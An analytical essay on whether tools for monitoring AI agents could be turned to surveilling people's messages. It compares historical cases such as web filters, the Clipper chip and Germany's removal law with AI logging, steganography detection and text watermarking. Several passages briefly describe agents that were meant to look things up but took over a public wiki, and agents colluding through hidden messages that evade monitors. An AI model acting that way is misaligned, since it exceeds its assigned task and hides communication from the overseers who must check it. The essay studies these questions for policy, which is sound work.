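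If the current negotiations fail, a temporary law lets services keep scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028. Encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The EU first allowed this scanning in 2021, as a three-year exception to its privacy rules. The exception was extended, then lapsed, and has since been restored. A deal in the current negotiations would make it permanent.

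The European record therefore supports part of the critics' warning, because a temporary power has become hard to give up. But after more than four years, the proposal covers less private communication than it did at the start, and it is still about child abuse. Parliament, courts and public opposition have so far limited the proposal, but a censor doesn't face these constraints.

### Germany's law and its imitators

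Laws are even easier to copy than software. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within a week. A company that systematically failed to do so faced a fine of up to 50 million euros. The law applied only to posts that already broke certain sections of the criminal code, such as those on incitement to hatred.

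Within weeks of the law's passage, members of Russia's ruling party introduced a bill that Reporters Without Borders called a copy-and-paste of it. In *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules, including Venezuela, Vietnam, Belarus, India and France. A year later the count was 25.

The laws modelled on Germany's left out many of its limits. Venezuela's law of November 2017 gave platforms six hours to remove messages that promoted hatred, and people who spread such messages faced up to 20 years in prison. The Venezuelan government also controlled the courts. Turkey's law of 2020 allowed the authorities to slow a platform's traffic by up to 90 per cent if it did not comply, and supporters of the law cited Germany when defending it.

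The evidence that the German law influenced other countries' laws is good where legislators cited it or repeated its wording. It is weak where a law merely resembles the German one, because several countries were worried about social media at the same time. The evidence that Germany caused the censorship is weaker still, since Russia already had a national list of banned websites in 2012 and Turkey had already blocked Twitter in 2014. These governments mainly gained a method for making foreign platforms delete content, and a reply to anyone who criticised them for using it.

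Article 18 of China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet companies to help the security services decrypt messages. When the law passed in December 2015, the legislative official Li Shouwei likewise defended the rule as basically the same as what other major countries did. He did not mention the difference in safeguards. A foreign government that wants a precedent can cite a democracy's decryption powers and ignore the legal limits that may protect that democracy's own citizens.

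France's Constitutional Council, by contrast, struck down most of a law with similar removal deadlines in June 2020 because the law restricted speech too much.

### Traders' phone calls

Some close monitoring has not spread beyond its original use. Banks must record the calls and messages in which their traders arrange deals, and EU rules in force since 2018 require them to keep these records for at least five years. Regulators drew on such records in 2014, when they fined several large banks for manipulating currency markets and quoted the traders' remarks in electronic chat rooms. Like OpenAI's agents, the traders had written openly where their employers could have looked.

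There is no sign that these rules have led democracies to record everybody's calls. The duty applies only to a licensed occupation, and traders know about it when they take the job. The employer keeps the records, and a regulator has a defined reason to ask for them. But the monitoring did drive some conversations to unrecorded channels. In December 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay American regulators $200 million because its staff had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones without keeping records.

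Privacy International, a British campaign group, reported in 2014 that Nice Systems and Verint, both known for call-recording products that businesses use, had supplied monitoring centres to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. These were interception products made for governments, so they did not result from the trading rules. But the companies had the relevant skills and were willing to sell to both businesses and governments.

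### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the American government proposed a way to encrypt telephone calls that would still let the police listen. Manufacturers would build phones with the Clipper chip, which held a secret key. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and police with legal authority would collect both halves. At the start of every call, the chip would send a block of data that anyone with its key could use to decrypt the conversation.

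A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop people from replacing this block with a false one, because the receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was right. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 possibilities. A user could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then still be encrypted, but the police would recover a useless key. He calculated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average on the hardware he tested, too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for stored messages.

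The flaw embarrassed the government, but lack of demand probably did more to end the project. Use of the chip was voluntary, and few private customers wanted a phone whose encryption key the government held. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want one, and anyone with a computer could get strong encryption software for free. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

The US government sought access to private calls through both the Clipper chip and the wiretapping law of 1994. Telephone companies had to obey the law, and their customers could not see or remove the function it required, whereas the Clipper chip depended on people choosing to use a device that would expose them.

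### Whether censors needed the tools

The rival explanation for most of this history is that authoritarian states censor because they want to, and will find the means whatever democracies build. This fits well with events in Pakistan, where five companies refused to bid in 2012 but Netsweeper's filter was in use a year later. When Sandvine left, Geedge replaced it and the filtering continued. Tong and Cai point out that Geedge's foreign customers had long records of surveillance and censorship before they hired it. Geedge also built its products partly from free software intended for ordinary data processing.

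After the uprising of January 2011, the Tunisian authorities stopped blocking political websites but continued to filter others, including those they considered indecent. The country still had the means to block political sites, but its government had changed.

The rival explanation is less convincing about how well states can censor. Suppliers affect what a government can censor, though not what it wants to censor. Governments paid for these products, which suggests that making their own would have been slower, more expensive or worse. The Gulf states could hardly have sorted 25 million websites into categories themselves, and we know they relied on someone else's categories because they blocked Twitter as a dating site. In 2018, Pakistan wanted a system that searched for immoral keywords but didn't get one, because nobody could supply a version that worked.

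The explanation also does not cover every case. The Greek intruders used a function that was in the network because governments wanted a lawful way to tap phones. Without it, even determined intruders would have needed another way to listen, though they might have found one.

Political will seems to explain which states censor, while the available tools affect how quickly, cheaply and precisely they do it. When one supplier refuses to sell, another usually appears, so a refusal mostly delays the state's access to the tool. Pakistan's experience suggests that the delay may be short where several companies sell the same kind of product. It may be longer when only one or two companies can make the tool, but none of these cases tests that.

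### Conditions that went with spread

| Tool | Could others get it ready-made? | Did a new target need only a new list, setting or order? | Could the people watched avoid it? | Did its use spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and office filters | Yes | Yes | Only with circumvention tools | To at least nine states' internet providers |
| Traffic-management equipment | Yes | Yes | Only with circumvention tools | To censors in Pakistan, Egypt and elsewhere |
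| Telephone interception | Yes | Yes | Not on ordinary calls | To Iran and Pakistan, and to intruders |
| BT's abuse-image blocking | Already in place | Yes | Partly, by changing provider | To piracy |
| Apple's photo scanner | No, Apple withdrew it | Yes | Yes, by not using iCloud | No |
| Germany's removal law | Yes, the text was public | Yes, by redefining illegal speech | No | To other states, with fewer safeguards |
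| Recording of traders | Yes | Yes | Only by using other channels or leaving the job | Not to the general public |
| Clipper chip | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes, by buying another phone | No |

Monitoring tools spread most readily when a new user could get them ready-made and change their target without rebuilding them. The web filters are the plainest example, since someone could turn a filter meant to protect children against an opposition by ticking a few boxes and adding some addresses. Apple's scanner would have been as easy to redirect, which is why people objected more to the list of images it would search for than to the software.

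Where a tool was installed also mattered. Filters and interception systems were installed in the networks of internet and telephone companies, which governments could give orders to, and the companies' customers had no say. The Clipper chip failed because it depended on the people it would expose choosing to buy it.

The recording of traders met most of the technical conditions but did not spread to the public. A ready-made tool spreads only if someone with authority over a larger group also wants to monitor that group. The law required recording only for a particular job, and governments that wanted to listen to everyone else already had interception systems in the telephone network. When a government did want to censor, a tool's original purpose did not prevent that use, and countries that imported the tool rarely adopted the legal safeguards that had applied to it.

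There are few known cases, and researchers know about them mainly because something went wrong or attracted publicity. Many other monitoring tools must have stayed in their first use without anyone writing about them, so the table can't show how often tools spread. It is a more reliable guide to what made spread easy in the known cases, above all a finished product with a replaceable list, installed where the people it monitored could not refuse it.

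## Whether rules for watching AI agents would reach human messages

Some of the monitoring that companies and governments are building around AI closely fits the pattern of these older cases, but some hardly fits it. None of the studies and legal texts discussed below examines whether tools for watching AI agents have spread to people's messages, so the judgements here about spread are inferred from the older cases.

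| Kind of monitoring | Whose words it reads | Who holds the tool | What a censor would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator's logs of its own agents | The agents', and those of people who write to them or whose files they open | The company that runs the agents | Order the company to search the logs for something else |
| Detectors for hidden messages in any text | Anyone's | Anyone with a copy | Feed in people's messages |
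| A duty on public platforms to find agents | Every user's | The platform | Use the results against human users |
| Compulsory marks on AI-written text | Those of anyone who writes with AI | The AI company, and whoever can use its detector | Get access to the detector, or make the mark identify the user |

### What an agent's log contains

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework from August 2026, proposes that operators log each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate output and the relevant context, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Each agent would also have a lasting identity linked to the person or organisation it works for. An industry standard called AIUC-1 already requires companies that adopt it to keep such logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on advice from 23 experts, suggests that after a security incident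 a company should report information such as the agent's memory, its use of tools and how much it could do without human approval.

Both proposals concern agents' records rather than messages between people, but those records can include people's messages. An agent that manages Alice's email also reads Bob's emails to her, so a log of the agent's context would contain them, although Bob never agreed to deal with an AI. The agent's memory might contain them too, and an incident report could then pass them to a regulator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. This worry is realistic, since hackers have already copied information about American wiretaps.

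The European Union already requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Nolan. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but wouldn't say when. The United States had no such requirement in September, and Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, wants US transparency laws extended to cover these incidents.

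*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office told companies in July that analysing how people use a model can form part of monitoring it after release. For a chatbot, this analysis may involve reading what people typed. The AI Office wouldn't necessarily see any conversations, since a company could do the analysis itself and report only totals.

A censor could use an operator's logs without rebuilding anything. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The order was public and lasted only a few months, but it shows that someone with legal authority can find a new use for such records. In China the extra danger is probably small, because companies there must already police their users. It is greater in countries where the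 state can give orders to AI companies but hasn't yet built much monitoring itself.

### Detectors that anyone can copy

A detector that works from text alone needs even less adaptation. Someone who uses it to check agents' status reports can run it on restaurant reviews written by people instead. Because it is software, it is also easier to copy than the filtering equipment that Sandvine shipped to Pakistan.

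The detector would still miss well-hidden messages and raise mostly false alarms on a large platform, but these flaws give Alice only limited protection. A censor may put up with the false alarms, as the operators of China's firewall did. A state could also run the detector only on people it already suspects, who may be more likely to hide messages. If Alice's software uses an older method, the detector might well catch her.

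The more promising tests for agents depend on things that don't exist for people, such as a fresh copy of the reader or a complete record of what the writer had seen. A company that invests in these tests would therefore give censors less to reuse than one that trains a better text classifier. This seems to me the clearest case in which good oversight of agents also helps protect the privacy of dissidents. The exception is a marketplace where agents from many companies meet, because whoever runs it may have only the text.

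Keeping detectors secret wouldn't necessarily help dissidents either. People who write tools for hiding messages need detectors to find their own mistakes, just as the developers of Shadowsocks needed to know the firewall's rules.

### Looking for agents on public sites

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) put the duty of disclosure on the companies that supply AI agents. An agent should disclose that it is an AI, and for whom it is acting, wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a human. EU law doesn't ask websites to look for agents like the ones from OpenAI that took over a stranger's wiki. Platforms that only host other people's AI-written material don't have to label it, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve existing marks.

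A duty to find agents would be much more intrusive, because a site can't find them without examining all its users. The agents on the German wiki were easy to recognise, but a more careful agent would write slowly under an ordinary name. The site might then have to ask everyone to prove they are human, probably with an identity document or a credential derived from one.

That would be worse than a detector for Alice, who posts her reviews under a false name, because it would connect her to everything she had posted, whether or not any of it hid a message. Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove the holder is a person without revealing who, but a government that wants names could require credentials that identify the holder. Of the four kinds of monitoring, this one is most like the older cases. The platform would run it, users could avoid it only by leaving, and a censor could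 get the results just by asking.

Identities for agents are a milder alternative, since people wouldn't have to show anything. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no US federal law on the subject, and no technical standard that covers every stage at which a person delegates authority to an agent. The effect on privacy would depend heavily on whether an agent's identity displays its owner's name to every website or is a number that only the issuer can connect to a name, for example after a court order.

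### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical mark in AI-written text that lets anyone with the detection key identify the text's origin. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published one method in 2023. The software uses a secret key and the previous word to sort the model's vocabulary into green and red groups, then makes the green words somewhat more likely.

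Suppose again that the model has written "The train was". For the next word, the key makes "full" and "cancelled" green and "late" red. The software triples the weight of the green words and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

| Next word | Model's probability | Colour | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.50 | red | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| full | 0.25 | green | 0.75 | 0.375 |
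| cancelled | 0.25 | green | 0.75 | 0.375 |

A word's colour depends on the word before it, so "late" may be green in the next sentence. Readers don't notice, because all three words make sense.

The detector has the key but needs neither the model nor the prompt. It works out the colour of every word in a text and counts the green ones. If the two groups are the same size, about half the words in a text without the watermark will be green. For a text of *n* words with *g* green ones, the detector calculates

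*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2),

which measures how far the count is from half, in standard deviations. If 130 words out of 200 are green, *z* is about 4.2. Chance alone would produce so many green words in only about one text in 70,000. In a text of 20 words, 13 green ones are the same proportion but prove very little, because chance produces at least that many about 13 per cent of the time. Rewriting a text also weakens the mark, since the new words are as likely to be red as green.

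Other designs leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. They use the key to supply the random numbers that choose the words, much as Discop does. Google's SynthID-Text can work this way. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes the marks that AI companies introduced this summer as statistical and based on how the model picks its tokens.

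A watermark is a form of steganography. The AI company sends a one-bit message, "a model wrote this", that anyone with the key can read. The person who publishes the text passes the message on. With Claude, that person sees no label and can't turn the watermark off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*.

Mathematically, a mark can carry more than one bit. In a long enough text, a company could hide 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million accounts. A mark could therefore show only that a machine wrote the text, or also who requested it, depending on the company's choice and the law.

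### Labelling in China and the European Union

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) came first, taking effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put a hidden label in each file's metadata (the descriptive information at its beginning) and visible labels on several kinds of output. People who post AI-written material must declare it.

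The marking duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period, which ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

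| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in text | Metadata compulsory, watermark encouraged | Under the code, a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens |
| What the mark contains | The AI service's name or code and a reference number for the item | That AI generated or altered the text |
| Duty on platforms | Check the metadata and label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected | None under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to keep marks |
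| Logs | At least six months for output supplied without a visible label | Optional under the code |
| Removing marks | Illegal if "malicious", as is supplying tools for it | Providers must make marks robust against removal |

The details of the European code come from Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The code also requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that someone checking a text won't have to try each company's detector in turn.

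China's AI-labelling rules are less strict on platforms in practice than they sound. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates an article by Yu Yonghe, who runs the technical side of China's internet regulator. Yu says platforms don't have to run detection software and instead rely on users' declarations and whatever traces they happen to find. He also says the regulator chose metadata over watermarks because many smaller sites lacked the skills to handle watermarking. He reports that AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in about four months, and that platforms added notices to more than 220 million posts. These are the regulator's own figures, but AI labels would be common even if the true totals were a fraction of them.

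Neither set of rules has much to do with collusion between agents. The EU's guidelines exempt messages that pass only between machines, because the marks are meant to stop people from being deceived, so Article 50 won't help an operator find out what its agents are telling each other.

### Tracing an author

Yu writes that labels help establish what was generated, who generated it and where. The measures don't require a label to name the user. But the reference number could lead to the user if the AI service records which account produced each item, and Chinese law already requires online services to know who their users are. The police would use the label to find the service, then the service's records to find the account. The measures don't describe this procedure, but it would need no new technology.

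At present this works better for files than for messages. When Alice copies a paragraph out of a chatbot and pastes it into WeChat, the metadata is lost. But a watermark is part of the wording, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that its mark stays in copied text and may survive some editing.

The European mark lasts longer than the Chinese label but carries less information. Under the guidelines, marks should show how a text was made, not who made it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A censor would want to combine the two approaches by putting the Chinese reference number into a watermark. China's measures already encourage watermarks, and Yu says that work on them will continue. If a future Chinese standard required watermarks to carry the reference number, copied text would be traceable to an account. That change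 seems more important to watch for than any improvement in detectors for hidden messages.

The European system has a weaker version of the same problem. The code gives law enforcement, among others, free use of detectors without any limit on volume. Police can use a detector to find out which company's AI produced an anonymous letter, but not which user was behind it. If that company has kept its users' conversations, it could search them for the letter. The police would normally need legal authority for this.

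Even a watermark with no personal information could harm someone in some countries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Claude's watermark in a Chinese post would suggest that the writer had used a foreign service, perhaps through a VPN. Such evidence wouldn't be unusual, since Turkey prosecuted people for using a messaging app and Xinjiang's police app listed forbidden software. The law firm PLMJ says that under the code only specialists can check watermarks in free-form text, because those checks are less reliable. That restriction may keep the detector from censors for a while, but it will be hard to maintain if thousands of journalists, researchers and officials have access.

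### Unmarked text

Alice's stegotext comes from an open model on her own laptop, so it has no watermark, and she can't add a genuine one because she doesn't have an AI company's key. If nearly all AI-written text carried a watermark, a fluent, machine-like paragraph without one would stand out. The censor could conclude that its author had removed the watermark or used a private model.

To act on this, he would have to recognise AI writing without a mark. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that by the code's own account such detection isn't yet reliable enough. Plenty of innocent text will also be unmarked. The EU's marking duty covers finished open-source systems but not a bare model that someone downloads and builds on. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that the developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that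 he says removes Claude's watermark. He says he did it because he dislikes how Claude's watermarking works, and he doesn't mention dissidents, but everyone who uses such a tool makes Alice's text a little less unusual.

Chinese platforms can already label a post as "suspected" AI material when they find traces of it. Since so many posts carry a notice, the label alone is unlikely to lead to a police investigation. Alice could even declare her paragraph to be AI-written, which would be true and which the law requires. The declaration would also encourage the censor to compare her text with other AI text, and the security proofs are about that comparison. In a 2023 announcement, the University of Oxford predicted that AI-generated material would stop arousing suspicion once it became common. Compulsory labels may speed this up, because everyone would see how common the material is.

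Her position would change if China made watermarks compulsory and platforms began to reject text declared as AI-generated if it had no watermark. The present measures don't require that.

### People who write with AI and agents that write in public

Much of the text that these systems will examine mixes human and machine writing. Under the guidelines, such text counts as AI-generated for the purposes of marking. There is an exception for grammar and spelling corrections and for translation, as long as the meaning and style stay the same.

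The software doesn't follow the law so closely. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's mark may appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Suppose a Uyghur exile describes her brother's arrest in her own language and asks Claude to translate it into English. The facts and the argument are hers, but the translation may carry a mark. Someone who wanted to discredit her could run the detector and claim that a machine had written her testimony, even though the mark would show only that Claude had probably handled the text at some point.

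If a rule let companies or governments freely inspect AI-written text on the grounds that machines have no privacy, it would expose the messages of people who write in a second language or have trouble writing. They have more reason than confident writers to use AI assistants, and probably use them more.

EU law draws a different and more useful line for disclosure. If an assistant writes a letter and Alice reviews it and sends it herself, the guidelines treat her as the speaker, and the assistant doesn't have to announce itself. If the assistant contacts the recipient directly, it should say that it is an AI acting for Alice. The guidelines justify this by the need to know who is accountable for an agent's actions. That makes sense for an agent that signs contracts, but the disclosure would be a serious problem for Alice if she used an agent to send a tip to a newspaper. She would be wiser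 to send it herself.

It is unclear whether the AI Act's marking rules cover agents that write to each other on public sites. The exemption for messages between machines applies only if no human is exposed to them, and anybody could read the German wiki. But the Act also excludes research and testing before a product's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether this exclusion covers agents that were supposed to look things up but started editing instead, so the marking rules may not have applied to those 15,000 edits.

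### Three positions

Schroeder de Witt has argued that hidden channels are valuable to journalists and aid workers, and has also warned about AI agents that collude in secret. These views are consistent only if there is some way to treat the two kinds of user differently. His team filed a patent on its 2023 method and planned to license it for free for responsible non-commercial use, including humanitarian work. A licence can't keep the two kinds of user apart, because colluding agents would ignore it.

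Supporters of strict monitoring want operators to record and read everything their agents write. The incidents of 2026 are a strong argument for this, since OpenAI could have read the agents' messages but did not for weeks. The best objection is that agents handle people's correspondence, so a complete record of the agents would also contain some information about everyone who deals with them.

If operators deleted all logs after a few weeks, investigators could lose evidence they needed. Outsiders noticed the German wiki three months after the first edits. It would be better to keep logs from training and testing for years and delete customers' data much sooner. Both of OpenAI's incidents involved agents in training or under test, whose work presumably contained few private letters. But if an agent misbehaved while working for a customer, the evidence might be gone before anyone noticed.

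Defenders of unrestricted privacy tools think that anyone should be free to write, publish and use software that hides messages. David Kaye's argument about encryption supports them, at least for people. Their opponents correctly point out that an agent can run the same software. But even under a ban, a capable agent could probably write the program itself from a published description, since the methods have been public for years. A ban would also do little about a gang that runs its own agents, since the gang is already breaking the law. An operator doesn't need a ban, because it can prevent its agents from installing the software on its computers.

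The third position is separation by speaker, under which operators monitor their agents and nobody monitors people. It appeals to the intuition that people have a right to communicate secretly and agents don't. But a text doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it, so enforcing the rule on a public site would require someone to examine people in order to distinguish them from agents. A government could also read a dissident's messages on the pretext that it suspected her account of being an agent.

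Rules can instead separate agents' messages from human ones by where they originate. An operator knows which programs on its computers are its agents without analysing any text, and it can record what they do before their messages mix with anyone else's. Nobody then needs to classify texts on public sites. The drawback is that agents with no responsible operator go unwatched unless the police have some other reason to investigate, as they do with human criminals. I think this is the most defensible of the three positions, mainly because it doesn't require a detector that nobody knows how to build. How serious the drawback is depends on how many such agents there turn out to be, and nobody has a good estimate.

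### Limits that might hold

It follows that agents should be monitored at the operator rather than in the network. This would have been enough in both of OpenAI's incidents, since the company was running the agents. Telephone interception was so easy to reuse because everybody's calls passed through the same equipment, and monitoring at the operator avoids that. But it protects human messages less as more people write through AI assistants, because the assistants' operators then hold a growing share of human correspondence. It doesn't protect people in a country where the state can tell every operator what to look for.

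Democracies would lose little by keeping a promise not to ban steganography software. A ban would be awkward to write, since a watermark is itself a message hidden in text, and lawmakers would have to exempt what the AI Act requires. China's narrower ban covers tools that maliciously remove or conceal labels. Alice's software doesn't remove a label, because her text never had one, but the measures don't define "malicious", so she couldn't be sure a court would agree that her software is legal.

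Writing a narrow purpose into the law has a mixed record. It can restrain a government that has independent courts, and European data protection law gives the rule against identifying authors some force, even though the guidelines themselves are not binding. But the countries that imitated Germany's social media law left out its limits, and there is no reason to expect better from countries that imitate a law on monitoring AI agents. The wording also matters, because The Strategist reports that China defines AI safety in a way that puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. A government with that definition could copy a law that permits monitoring "for AI safety" without changing it. It would have to rewrite a law that permits an operator to record its own agents' actions and forbids it to search customers' messages for anything else.

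Export controls look like the weakest of these limits for this technology. The Strategist calls for restrictions on the export of surveillance technology, and controls on equipment put pressure on Sandvine. But a text detector is a file, and researchers publish such files so that others can check their work. China also has its own capable language models. Controls might delay the sale of a complete system with technical support, which is what Geedge's customers were paying for. Broadly drafted controls could also stop developers of privacy tools from sharing the detectors they need for testing.

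The Strategist's other proposals may be more useful. It calls for companies to disclose hidden moderation filters and for legal protection for the researchers and journalists who test them. Outsiders discovered much of what is known about the spread of web filters by testing connections from inside the countries concerned. If an AI company began monitoring for forbidden opinions, people who could safely test the service would have a fair chance of noticing.
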